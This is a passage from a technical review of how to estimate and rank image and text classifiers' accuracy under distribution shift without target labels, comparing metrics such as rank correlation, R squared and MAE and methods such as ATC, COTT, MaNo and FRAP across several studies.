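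Rank correlation (rho) is a suitable measure when the estimates are used to choose a model. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023) explains that developers often pick the model that ranks first on validation accuracy or a similar criterion, so rank correlation directly measures how useful a criterion would be to them. The same applies to early stopping, where the candidates are versions of one network from different points in its training.

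Two invented estimators show how far rho and MAE can disagree.

| Model | True accuracy | Always 10 points too high | Always the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 80 | 74 |
| 2 | 72 | 82 | 74 |
| 3 | 74 | 84 | 74 |
| 4 | 76 | 86 | 74 |
| 5 | 78 | 88 | 74 |
| **MAE** | | 10 | 2.4 |
| **Rho** | | 1 | Undefined, as all estimates are tied |

The estimator that is always too high identifies the best model but would mislead anyone who needs at least 80% accuracy. The constant estimator is close to the truth for every model but doesn't help in choosing among them. A developer who follows one model across many target sets and reports its source accuracy each time is also using a constant estimator, and its MAE is the average size of the change in accuracy. This can be low when the shifts are mild, so another estimator's MAE means little until we compare it with this baseline.

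R squared is also unaffected by a constant error, or by errors that grow in proportion to the drop in accuracy. Suppose a model's true accuracies on three target sets are 80%, 60% and 40%, and the estimates are 80%, 75% and 70%. The points lie exactly on a line, so R squared is 1, even though the estimated drops from 80% are only a quarter of the true ones.

R squared also depends on how much the accuracies vary. If the typical distance from the line is 4.5 points, R squared is 0.95 when the accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points, but only about 0.2 when their standard deviation is 5 points. Synthetic corruptions range from mild to severe and spread the accuracies widely, while the accuracies on a few natural target sets may be close together. A higher R squared on corruptions therefore does not necessarily mean smaller errors.

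### When R squared and rho disagree

Yu and colleagues use three plots to show how R squared and rho differ. Each point represents a trained model. Two of the plots use OfficeHome, a dataset of 65 object categories in four styles (art, clip art, product images and real-world images).

| Score | Target data | R squared | Rho | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaNo | OfficeHome, real-world images | 0.912 | 0.475 | A few models have accuracies below 40% |
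| MDE | PACS, art paintings | 0.881 | −0.911 | The score falls as accuracy rises |
| Dispersion score | OfficeHome, product images | 0.475 | 0.793 | Accuracy rises with the score, but not along a straight line |

In the MaNo plot, the few weak models produce most of the variation in accuracy, so a line fits well as long as the scores separate these models from the rest. For example, suppose eight models have accuracies within a few points of 80% and two have about 35%. If the scores form the same two clusters but order the eight good models at random, a user choosing among those eight would do no better than chance. R squared would still be about 0.98, while rho would average about 0.5.

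The MDE plot differs because R squared for a straight line is the square of the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, so it doesn't show whether the correlation is positive or negative. Yu and colleagues count this against R squared, since if a score falls as accuracy rises, a user who picked the model with the highest score would get one of the worst. But a user who knows the direction beforehand can reverse the score. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, reverse the sign of rho only for scores that by definition should fall as accuracy rises, such as COT's transport cost. A score that runs opposite to its expected direction therefore still gets a negative rho. Xie and colleagues report the absolute value of rho instead, so even a score that unexpectedly reversed the whole order would get 1.

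In Yu and colleagues' results, MDE has a negative rho on 23 of the 29 target sets. This looks more like a sign convention than a failure to rank. The negative values also affect the averages for each data set. On CIFAR-10-C, the mean rho over ten methods is 0.746, but would be 0.912 with MDE's sign reversed.

The dispersion score's plot is a better argument for rho, at least for choosing a model, because a curved relation can still put the models in nearly the right order. Yu and colleagues conclude that rho is the more suitable measure overall. But for a user who wants a percentage, the low R squared is useful because it shows that a straight line would convert the scores badly. The probit scale that Baek and colleagues use can straighten some curved relations, and Deng and colleagues apply it before measuring correlation.

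Yu and colleagues chose these plots as illustrations, so the plots do not show how often the two measures disagree. For example, MaNo's average rho over the four OfficeHome styles is 0.754, well above the 0.475 in the plot.

### Finding the best models

Rho gives the same weight to mistakes anywhere in the order. Among five models, swapping the two worst lowers rho as much as swapping the two best, but only the second swap matters to someone who will use one model. This mismatch between rho and the user's needs is greatest when most of the candidates are poor. ImageNet-A, for example, contains 7,500 images from 200 ImageNet classes, and its makers selected the images because a leading model of the time misclassified them. Most of the 109 models in Yu and colleagues' pool do badly on it, and few users would care about the order of those models.

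Yu and colleagues therefore suggest two additional measures. Precision@10% is the share of the models in the top tenth by score that are also in the top tenth by accuracy. Rho@10% is the rank correlation among the models in the top tenth by score. On ImageNet-A, MaNo has a rho of only 0.417 over all models, but its precision@10% is 0.818 (nine of eleven models) and its rho@10% is 0.927, so by these measures it is a good guide to the best models there. The exact contrast is uncertain because the benchmark's main results table gives MaNo's rho on ImageNet-A as 0.209, but both values are far below 0.927.

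The opposite happened on NICO++, which has 60 categories of object in six kinds of setting, such as grass, rock and water. In one test, ATC reached a rho of 0.952 but a rho@10% of only 0.455. This suggests that ATC ranked the leading models much less reliably than the whole pool, although Yu and colleagues consider ordinary rho sufficient in this case because few of the models are bad. The name "rho@10%" is also misleading here, because Yu and colleagues use the top ten models instead of the top tenth when there are fewer than 100, and this test has 30. ATC's precision of 0.8 therefore refers to the top third of the pool, where random guessing would give 0.33, compared with 0.10 on ImageNet-A.

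Deng and colleagues address the problem with a weighted form of Kendall's tau. The ordinary tau is the share of pairs that a score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. The weighted form gives more weight to pairs that include a highly ranked model, which avoids a sharp cut-off at ten models or 10%. But none of these measures account for the size of the differences in accuracy between models. If the ten best models are within a point of each other, choosing the wrong one hardly lowers accuracy.

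### Turning a score into an accuracy

Even if a surrogate score has a perfect rho, the hospital can't tell from the score alone whether its classifier reaches 80%. A regression fitted on labelled shifted sets can convert the score into an accuracy estimate, but only if the same line holds for the target shift. R squared on the labelled sets doesn't show whether it does, because the line was fitted to those sets.

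Xie and colleagues tested the conversion directly. They fitted a line for a ResNet18 network on ImageNet-C, used it to predict accuracy on versions of ImageNet-V2 with ten other kinds of corruption, including warps and colour distortions, and measured the MAE. For mean confidence and the dispersion score, the two collections followed separate trends. R squared could then be high within each collection even though a line fitted to one gave biased accuracy estimates on the other. MaNo's points stayed close to a common line. All the new sets were still corruptions. Deng and colleagues use a harder test, fitting the line on corruptions and checking how close natural target sets, such as sketches and art renditions, lie to it.

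The conversion also takes a lot of work when there are many models, since each may need its own line. Fitting lines for 109 models on the 95 corrupted sets of ImageNet-C would take 10,355 test runs. Ranking the models by their raw scores avoids this work, but only makes sense if a given score corresponds to roughly the same accuracy for every model.

### One architecture or many

Whether it does depends partly on how much the models in the pool differ in architecture, the way a network's layers are arranged. In an invented example with mean confidence as the score, three models share an architecture that makes them overconfident by 20 points, and three others share one that makes them overconfident by only 1 point.

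| Architecture | True accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 65, 70 | 80, 85, 90 |
| B | 75, 80, 85 | 76, 81, 86 |

Rho is 1 within each architecture but only 0.2 across all six models. The model with the highest confidence is less accurate than every model with architecture B.

Yu and colleagues note that several earlier studies computed correlations only within one architecture, and that most of the results were above 0.95. They consider this test too easy, because users usually have to choose among models with different architectures, so they compute rho over pools that mix architectures. The results can be much lower: on ImageNet-C, MaNo's rho is 0.453 in their benchmark, while Xie and colleagues report about 0.998.

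However, the two figures also differ in the range of corruption tested, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of mixing architectures alone. Xie and colleagues correlated each trained network's scores with its accuracies across test sets that ranged from mild to severe corruption. Yu and colleagues compared 109 networks at only the most severe level. A score that tracks the severity of the corruption can do very well in the first test even if it cannot distinguish accurate networks from inaccurate ones.

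Mixing different kinds of models does not always lower the correlation. If a pool contains weak old networks and strong new ones, a score that only separates these two groups can get a fairly high rho, even if it orders the models within each group at random. The choice of models also affects the correlation in other ways. Deng and colleagues used a different pool of 180 ImageNet models and 90 models trained on images and text, and report a rho of 0.781 for MaNo on ImageNet-A, far above both of Yu and colleagues' figures.

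A score can get a high rho on a mild shift even if it adds little to the source accuracy, which developers already know and which ranks models well on target sets such as CIFAR-10.1. This can happen with ATC and DoC because both use the source accuracy in their calculations. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), a study of how well various metrics predict performance after a shift, pools models of all architectures, augmentation methods and fine-tuning methods, and also correlates each metric with the part of the target performance that source accuracy does not explain. This correlation would be a useful addition to comparisons of accuracy estimators.

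### Noise in the comparisons

Researchers can measure the true accuracy only on a limited number of inputs. If the accuracy is p and there are N inputs, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

When accuracy is near 50%, the standard error of the accuracy measured on the 180 blond men in CelebA is about 3.7 points. Even an estimator that gave the exact accuracy for blond men in general would differ from that measured accuracy by about 3 points on average. With 10,000 images, the standard error would be 0.5 points.

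Ranking models on the same images removes some of this noise, because an unusually hard set of images lowers the accuracy of all of them, but much of it remains on small sets. If two equally good models give different answers on 20% of the 180 images, the difference between their measured accuracies has a standard error of 3.3 points. The measured order of models this close together is largely due to chance, and no estimator can be expected to reproduce it.

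Rho also varies by chance because it is computed from a limited number of models. If a score is unrelated to accuracy and the n models are independent, the standard error of rho is 1/√(n − 1), or about 0.19 for 30 models and 0.10 for 109. With 30 models, roughly one useless score in twenty would get a rho above 0.36 or below −0.36, and testing ten methods in a benchmark makes such a result more likely. The standard error of rho@10% is above 0.3, so ATC's 0.455 on NICO++ could be due to chance.

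These figures assume that the models are independent, but the 30 CelebA models are not. Yu and colleagues combined two architectures with three sets of pretrained weights and trained each combination with five random seeds. Models that differ only in their seed are likely to have similar scores and accuracies. If all five models in each group were identical, the 30 models would carry only as much information as six, and the standard error would rise to 0.45. The true standard error is probably between 0.19 and 0.45. The CIFAR-10 results have the same problem to a lesser degree, since the 57 models are 19 architectures with three seeds each.

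Correlations across test sets have the same weakness. The 95 sets in ImageNet-C are versions of the same photographs, in groups of five that differ only in severity, so they provide much less evidence than 95 unrelated data sets would. On the RxRx1 microscope images, Xie and colleagues tested 12 methods on three networks, and 34 of the 36 combinations got a rho of 1.000, while the other two got 0.500. These are the only absolute values rho can take with three test sets and no ties, which suggests that each correlation was computed from only three sets. A score that ordered three sets at random would get an absolute rho of 1 a third of the time.

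## One model on many test sets: how large the errors are

The earliest broad comparisons test one fixed classifier on many target sets. In 2021 Guillory and colleagues used this design to compare confidence with distances between source and target features as predictors of accuracy. None of the distances they tried, including the Fréchet distance and MMD, predicted accuracy reliably. Difference of confidences (DoC) did better on both synthetic and natural shifts, and it cut the prediction error by almost half on several difficult natural shifts.

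Their preferred form of DoC is a regression, however, and fitting it requires labelled target sets that many developers don't have. Garg and colleagues therefore gave every method only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. This setup has become the usual one, and later papers have repeated much of the comparison with new methods added, so we can check the results against each other.

### The errors on corruptions, natural shifts and new subgroups

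Most of Garg and colleagues' image results come from the DenseNet121 network. For Amazon and CivilComments, they fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. They trained each network with four random seeds, fitted a temperature on source validation data, and computed the MAE over the target sets in each group. The table shows some results after temperature scaling. Living-17 is a BREEDS data set with 17 broad classes of living things.

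| Target sets | AC | DoC | IM | GDE | ATC-MC | ATC-NE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.50 | 6.23 | 2.17 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 8.51 | 7.90 | 10.12 | 6.32 | 2.53 | 4.89 |
| FMoW | 12.84 | 4.45 | 4.31 | 5.74 | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| RxRx1 | 4.84 | 5.98 | 5.72 | 6.03 | 4.56 | 4.47 |
| Amazon | 2.38 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 17.87 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| CivilComments | 11.03 | 10.99 | 10.80 | 16.65 | 7.14 | 7.14 |
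| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.46 | 10.14 | 11.05 | 9.87 | 3.95 | 4.21 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.11 | 25.73 | 26.96 | 23.53 | 14.49 | 11.39 |

*MAE in percentage points.*

One of the two versions of ATC has the lowest error in every row. On the natural ImageNet shifts, ATC-NE is off by less than a point on average. DoC is the best of the older methods there, and its average error is about seven times as large. An estimate as close as ATC-NE's would be good enough for most deployment decisions.

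Garg and colleagues report that ATC's estimates are two to four times more accurate than those of older methods. This fits many of the image benchmarks, but the gain is smaller on field data. The best older method has 1.6 times the error of ATC-NE on FMoW, 1.5 times on CivilComments, 1.4 times on Amazon and only 1.1 times on RxRx1. The RxRx1 difference is 0.37 points, while the standard deviation of ATC-NE's error across seeds is 0.26, and with a ResNet50 network AC had a slightly smaller error. Garg and colleagues also give a range of 0.4 to 5.8 points for ATC's errors on CIFAR, ImageNet, MNIST and WILDS, which leaves out the 7.14 on CivilComments.

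The field results come from few target sets. Amazon has two and RxRx1 has three, one of which is unshifted test data. All the confidence-based methods have low errors on Amazon, possibly because the shift is mild rather than because the methods are good. Comparing them with an estimator that always reports the source accuracy would settle this, but neither Garg and colleagues nor the later studies in this section report such a comparison.

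GDE is competitive on ImageNet and fails on text. The two DistilBERT models it compares start from the same pretrained weights and train for only three epochs on Amazon and five on CivilComments, so they probably share many of their mistakes. This explanation is a guess, but Lu and colleagues later reproduced the failure, measuring a GDE error of 17.04 points on Amazon, close to the 17.87 in the table.

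Temperature scaling greatly reduces AC's error, from 18.13 to 6.02 points on the natural ImageNet shifts and from 33.53 to 12.84 on FMoW. The error of 12.84 has a standard deviation of 12.06 between seeds, so at least one of the four networks must have remained badly calibrated. ATC gains less because it starts from a much lower error, and on the ImageNet corruptions scaling raises ATC-NE's error from 2.61 to 4.89 points. ATC-MC is clearly the better choice there, but a developer without target labels couldn't know this in advance, so the lower of the two ATC figures in each row is slightly too favourable to the method.

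New subgroups cause the largest errors. On Living-17, ATC-NE's error rose from 4.21 points with familiar subgroups to 11.39 with new ones. On Nonliving-26, which has 26 broad classes of objects, it rose from 10.26 to 18.26. ATC is still the best method on these sets, but an accuracy estimate of 80% is of little use to a developer who has to allow for an error of 18 points.

Garg and colleagues also used BREEDS to test the regression that Guillory and colleagues proposed. They fitted a line that predicts true accuracy from DoC on labelled sets with familiar subgroups, then applied it to sets with new subgroups.

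| New subgroups | ATC-MC | DoC | DoC with regression | Share of DoC's error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 8.0 | 22.2 | 8.6 | 61% |
| Entity-30 | 10.2 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 50% |
| Living-17 | 10.1 | 24.3 | 13.7 | 44% |
| Nonliving-26 | 19.4 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 39% |

The regression removes between 39% and 61% of DoC's error, so labelled examples of one kind of shift do help with another. But it needs about a hundred labelled target sets to reach roughly the accuracy that ATC-MC reaches with none. (ATC-MC's errors here are lower than in the main results, which give 14.49 for Living-17. Garg and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

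### Estimates that are too optimistic

Lu and colleagues plotted estimated against true error for each target set and found that AC and ATC mostly overestimate accuracy. This makes an MAE of 18 points on Nonliving-26 more worrying than if the estimates were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. For some of the Nonliving-26 sets, ATC predicted an error of about 10% when the classifier was wrong on nearly every image.

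Lu and colleagues trace this to the mix of classes that a network predicts. On corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, the error of AC rose with the gap between the predicted and true class proportions, and so did the error of GDE. A plausible explanation is that a strong corruption makes the network overpredict a few classes while remaining confident, and that a second network trained on the same data overpredicts similar classes, so neither confidence nor agreement reveals the problem. The relation is empirical, and they say that they have no theory for it.

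COT and COTT use the source class proportions to detect such cases. Lu and colleagues tested them in a close copy of Garg and colleagues' experiment. They used ResNet18 on CIFAR, ResNet50 on the other image data and DistilBERT on text, with three seeds and temperature scaling throughout.

| Target sets | AC | GDE | ATC-MC | ATC-NE | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 9.10 | 8.84 | 4.20 | 3.37 | 2.17 | 1.70 |
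| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 10.83 | 11.36 | 6.80 | 6.63 | 2.09 | 2.59 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 10.34 | 6.54 | 1.59 | 3.41 | 3.24 | 1.42 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.50 | 5.62 | 3.57 | 2.60 | 3.88 | 2.41 |
| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 31.37 | 23.37 | 19.93 | 16.56 | 17.80 | 10.46 |
| Camelyon17 | 9.44 | 5.19 | 7.73 | 7.73 | 7.27 | 5.71 |
| RxRx1 | 5.21 | 7.48 | 6.53 | 6.86 | 3.25 | 5.82 |
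| Amazon | 2.62 | 17.04 | 1.63 | 1.54 | 2.43 | 2.01 |
| CivilComments | 1.54 | 8.70 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.23 | 4.68 |

*MAE in percentage points.*

COTT roughly halves the error of ATC-NE on the corruptions, though on ImageNet the simpler ATC-MC comes within 0.2 points of COTT. On new subgroups, COTT lowers the error by 6 points on Nonliving-26 and by about 3 on Entity-30. In the new-subgroup rows for Entity-13 and Living-17, seven of the eight methods have identical errors, probably because of a copying mistake, so those two comparisons are best ignored. The plots also show that COT and COTT avoid the extreme cases in which ATC estimated almost no error.

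COTT's advantage disappears on field data. GDE is best on Camelyon17, COT on RxRx1, ATC-NE on Amazon, and IM on CivilComments, where its error is 0.86 points, less than a fifth of COTT's. Lu and colleagues explain that COTT overestimates the error on CivilComments because class proportions differ between source and target in WILDS, which violates their central assumption. That assumption holds by construction on the corruption benchmarks, where COTT does best, because every corrupted set contains the same images with the same labels as the original test set.

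COTT underestimates the classifier's accuracy on CivilComments, so a developer who believes the estimate may pay for labels that weren't needed. ATC's errors on Nonliving-26 are more harmful because they would lead a developer to deploy a classifier that is nearly always wrong.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, deal with optimism more directly, by computing an upper bound on the error instead of an estimate. They train a second classifier on the first one's features so that it agrees with the first on source data and disagrees with it as often as possible on target data. Apart from a small allowance for sampling,

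error bound = source error + (disagreement on target − disagreement on source).

Suppose the first classifier has a source error of 5%, and the second disagrees with it on 1% of source inputs and 21% of target inputs. The bound on the first classifier's target error is then 5 + 21 − 1 = 25%. The bound is valid if the first classifier's error rises from source to target by no more than its disagreement with the second classifier does. Nobody can verify this condition without target labels, but it is hard to violate because the second classifier was trained to disagree with the first as much as possible on target inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg report that the condition held in almost all of their trials, while earlier estimators were accurate on average but greatly overestimated accuracy on a sizeable share of the shifts.

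The bound is looser as a result. If the true error in the example is 15%, a hospital that requires 80% accuracy will reject a classifier that is right 85% of the time. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis would do.

### An outside model as a reference

All the methods so far estimate a classifier's accuracy from its own outputs or from those of networks trained on the same source data. If they all make the same mistake, it is hard to detect. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a model trained on different data. This is either CLIP, which learned to match images with captions from a very large and varied collection, or the similar SigLIP. Either model can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a short text for each class.

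Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP) has three steps. It first looks for a temperature that brings CLIP's probabilities on the target data as close as possible to the classifier's, because CLIP's raw similarity scores differ so little between classes that they give nearly uniform probabilities. It then averages the two sets of probabilities for each image, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident. Finally, it takes the dot product of the classifier's probabilities and the averaged ones, and counts the image as an error if the result falls below a threshold. As in ATC, the threshold comes from source validation data.

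Suppose a classifier gives an image probabilities of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". If CLIP gives 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", the average is 0.71 for "cat" and 0.29 for "dog", and the score is 0.8 × 0.71 + 0.2 × 0.29 = 0.63. If CLIP instead gives 0.4 for "cat" and 0.6 for "dog", the score is 0.58. With a threshold of 0.60, FRAP would count the prediction as correct in the first case and wrong in the second, although the classifier's confidence is 0.8 in both.

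Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of data set and shift, most of them from the earlier studies. Averaged over all 18, the MAE is 6.53 points for FRAP with CLIP, 6.72 for COTT, 7.32 for FRAP with SigLIP, 8.45 for ATC-MC, 8.48 for ATC-NE, 12.30 for AC and 14.87 for GDE. FRAP with CLIP and COTT are each the best method in 6 of the 18 settings, and COT is best in another three.

FRAP's lead of 0.19 points over COTT means little unless we know how much the results vary. Li and colleagues report standard deviations of a few hundredths, such as 5.37 ± 0.05 for the new subgroups of Living-17. For the same group of target sets, Garg and colleagues found that the error of ATC-NE had a standard deviation of 1.72 points across seeds. The deviations Li and colleagues report may be fractions, so that 0.05 means 5 points, which would be far larger than the lead. Either way, the results don't show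 that FRAP is more accurate than COTT.

It is also unclear how much of FRAP's accuracy comes from CLIP. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with random probabilities unrelated to the image, the average error rose only to 8.10. They take this as a sign that the method is robust even to a useless reference. But with a random reference, FRAP is left with the classifier's own probabilities and a threshold fitted on source data, which makes it nearly the same as ATC. In the full results in the supplement to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, FRAP with a random reference is within two points of ATC-MC in each of the 18 settings, which supports this reading.

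CLIP itself therefore lowers the error from 8.10 to 6.53 points, but its effect varies widely between settings. Its error is lower than the random reference's by 6 points on average in 8 settings, the four with CIFAR images and the four with new BREEDS subgroups, and higher by about 2 points in the other 10. The threshold lowers the error more than CLIP does. Without it, the average score itself is the accuracy estimate, and the error is 10.04 points.

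The result on new subgroups makes sense because they are new only to the classifier, and CLIP has very likely seen captioned pictures of most dog breeds. Li and colleagues also tried the crudest way of using this knowledge, which is to treat CLIP's answers as the true labels and count how often the classifier disagrees. On the four sets of new subgroups, this method's average error was 2.8 points, compared with 5.9 for FRAP and 6.3 for COTT. Its error was 41 points on the satellite images of FMoW and 25 on handwritten digits, which CLIP classifies badly. A developer who can check CLIP's accuracy on labelled source data would have some warning of such a failure, so the crude method may deserve more attention than its overall average error of 10.32 suggests.

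The search for a temperature is harder to justify. Li and colleagues also ran FRAP with a fixed temperature similar to those the models learn in training, about 0.01 for CLIP. Fixing the temperature raised the average error from 6.53 to 6.61 with CLIP but lowered it from 7.32 to 5.65 with SigLIP, the lowest average in the paper. Li and colleagues still recommend the search, saying it protects against a badly scaled reference. That is a reasonable precaution for an unfamiliar model, but CLIP and SigLIP come with a usable scale.

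### Why the 2022 and 2026 results disagree

Many of these experiments overlap, so the same method should have similar errors in each. On ImageNet it does. On CIFAR-10 it does not.

| Method | CIFAR-10: Garg | CIFAR-10: Lu | CIFAR-10: Li | ImageNet: Garg | ImageNet: Lu | ImageNet: Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 6.89 | 5.97 | 11.54 | 6.02 | 8.50 | 5.81 |
| DoC | 6.07 | 5.38 | 11.54 | 5.76 | 7.43 | 6.28 |
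| IM | 5.74 | 5.87 | 11.55 | 6.50 | 8.62 | 7.10 |
| GDE | 4.77 | 5.90 | 7.04 | 6.23 | 5.62 | 6.27 |
| ATC-NE | 2.85 | 3.15 | 12.67 | 0.80 | 2.60 | 1.48 |
| COTT | – | 3.33 | 11.96 | – | 2.41 | 1.91 |

*MAE in percentage points on natural shifts, from the studies of Garg and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and Li and colleagues.*

ATC-NE is the best method on CIFAR-10 in the first two studies. In the third, it is the worst of the methods in the table, and its error of 12.67 points is more than four times what Garg and colleagues found. Standard networks lost 8 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, so assuming that their accuracy had not changed would have given an error of 8 points. If Li and colleagues' networks lost about as much, that assumption would have been more accurate than ATC-NE.

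Differences in architecture don't explain the gap. Both groups trained DenseNet121 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and in Garg and colleagues' earlier study ATC-NE's error was 2.85 points with DenseNet121 and 3.38 with ResNet18. Calibration doesn't explain the gap either. Li and colleagues don't say whether they applied temperature scaling, but ATC-NE's error in Garg and colleagues' experiment was only 2.99 points without it.

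The target data may differ, because Li and colleagues name CIFAR-10.1 in their main text but cite the paper that introduced CIFAR-10.2 in their supplement. Training length probably differs too. Garg and colleagues evaluated networks after 300 epochs and report that early stopping gave similar results, while Li and colleagues averaged over checkpoints from different epochs but do not list the epochs. Both differences could change the errors somewhat, but a third result suggests that neither is the main cause.

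Li and colleagues also report errors for a natural shift of CIFAR-100, and according to their supplement the target set is simply the ordinary CIFAR-100 test set. These images come from the same distribution as the training data, so there is no shift, and estimating accuracy should be easy. Garg and colleagues prove as much for ATC. If n validation inputs set the threshold, then with a probability of 95% ATC's error on new source data is at most

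2 √(ln 80 / 2n),

which is 4.2 points for 5,000 inputs and 3.0 points for 10,000. In Li and colleagues' results, ATC-MC is off by 12.65 points and ATC-NE by 13.24. The guarantee holds for any architecture, any number of epochs and any degree of miscalibration, so none of these can account for the errors. It does require that the network has not trained on the validation inputs. It would also allow errors this large if there were only about 500 of them.

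A second clue is that DoC is off by 13.15 points on the CIFAR-100 test set. DoC is correct whenever the classifier is as overconfident on the target data as on the validation data, which should be true of two samples from the same distribution. AC is off by almost the same amount, 13.02 points, so the classifiers' confidence matched their accuracy very closely on the validation data but differed from it by about 13 points on the test data.

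Networks behave like this when the validation images are among those they were trained on. A network may get 99% of its training images right with 99% confidence. It then appears perfectly calibrated, so AC and DoC coincide. ATC's threshold falls so low that only 1% of the training images score below it, and most of the mistakes on new images still score above it. The comparison between studies is consistent with this. GDE uses no validation data, and its error on CIFAR-10 differs least between the three studies. The errors of the methods that set a threshold or a correction from validation data all moved to between 11 and 13 points.

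This remains a guess. Neither the paper nor the supplement describes how Li and colleagues set validation data aside, and a mistake in preparing the images or describing the target set could produce some of the same results. Reused training images also would not explain why GDE is off by 11.72 points on the CIFAR-100 test set. The numbers establish only that something other than a distribution shift is causing errors of more than ten points in the CIFAR experiments.

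Other mismatches have more ordinary explanations, or none yet. On MNIST (handwritten digits), Garg and colleagues found errors of 3.50 points for ATC-NE and 14.81 for AC, while Li and colleagues found the reverse order, with 13.80 for ATC-NE and 1.97 for AC. The first study used a fully connected network and the second a small convolutional one. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, GDE's error is about 5 points in the older study and about 30 in the newer one, and these two results alone add 2 points to GDE's average of 14.87. On CivilComments, AC is off by 11.03 points in one of the studies by Garg and Lu and by 1.54 in the other. Garg and colleagues split the comments by the demographic identity they mention, and Lu and colleagues may have split them differently.

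The CIFAR problem also affects the ranking of the methods. FRAP has its largest advantage in those four settings, so leaving them out changes the averages a good deal.

| Method | All 18 settings | Without the four CIFAR settings |
|---|---|---|
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 | 6.9 |
| FRAP with CLIP, fixed temperature | 6.61 | 5.3 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 7.32 | 6.3 |
| FRAP with SigLIP, fixed temperature | 5.65 | 5.2 |
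| FRAP with random reference | 8.10 | 6.4 |
| COTT | 6.72 | 5.2 |
| ATC-NE | 8.48 | 6.6 |
| ATC-MC | 8.45 | 6.7 |

*MAE in percentage points. The averages in the last column are calculated from Li and colleagues' results.*

In the remaining 14 settings, the version of FRAP that ranks first in the paper's comparison is less accurate than both COTT and the FRAP variant with a random reference. With a fixed temperature, CLIP and SigLIP each improve on the random reference by about a point, so an outside model seems to help, but only enough to match COTT.

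FRAP's results on CIFAR also look less impressive next to the older studies. On the CIFAR-10 corruptions, FRAP has the lowest error that Li and colleagues report, 3.24 points, compared with 9.56 for COTT. But Lu and colleagues measured 1.70 points for COTT and 3.37 for ATC-NE on the same corruptions. The difference is larger on CIFAR-100, where FRAP's error is 11.42 points in the new study and COTT's is 2.59 in the old one. The studies used different networks, so these figures can't rank the methods, but it is unclear whether FRAP would have any advantage on CIFAR if the other methods worked as well as they did in the older study.

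## One model on many test sets: which scores follow accuracy

Other researchers also keep one model fixed but correlate a surrogate score with the model's true accuracy over many shifted test sets. A high correlation is useful even if nobody converts the score to an accuracy estimate. For example, a developer with many unlabelled data sets could label the lowest-scoring ones first, which only requires the scores to rank the data sets correctly.

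Weijian Deng and Liang Zheng introduced this design in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2021). They treated accuracy estimation as a regression problem in which each example is a whole data set. To get enough examples, they made hundreds of versions of a labelled set, each with a different combination of image transformations. The transformations preserve what the images show, so the original labels still apply and the true accuracy on each version is easy to measure. They then fitted a regression that predicts accuracy from the Fréchet distance. In the same year, with Stephen Gould, they replaced the distance with the network's accuracy at predicting image rotation. Later studies have tested both scores, and newer ones, on several kinds of shift.

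### Corruptions, new subgroups and image styles

The paper that introduced MaNo contains one of the broadest comparisons. Xie and colleagues computed MaNo and 11 other scores for ResNet18, ResNet50 and WRN-50-2, a wider version of ResNet50. They tested synthetic shift on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and smaller images. They tested subpopulation shift on the four BREEDS data sets, and natural shift on PACS, OfficeHome, the RxRx1 microscope images and DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles.

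| Score | Synthetic: R² | Synthetic: rho | Subpopulation: R² | Subpopulation: rho | Natural: R² | Natural: rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaNo | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| COT | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Rotation prediction | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| AC | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
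| Fréchet distance | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Entropy | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| ATC | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| GDE | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Dispersion score | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| MDE | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Projection norm | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

*Averages over networks and data sets, calculated from the results that Xie and colleagues give for each network. The natural shifts exclude RxRx1, which seems to have only three test sets. Rotation prediction and GDE have no results on ImageNet.*

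On corrupted images, every score has a rho of at least 0.94, but any score that tracks the severity of the corruption would do well there. Xie and colleagues prove that MaNo rises exactly when a measure of the network's average uncertainty falls, and networks usually become less certain as the corruption gets worse.

The high R squared values don't rule out large errors either. Mean confidence reaches an R squared of 0.98 on ImageNet-C, but when Garg and colleagues and Lu and colleagues used it directly as an accuracy estimate on corrupted ImageNet images, it was off by 8.5 and 10.3 points, respectively.

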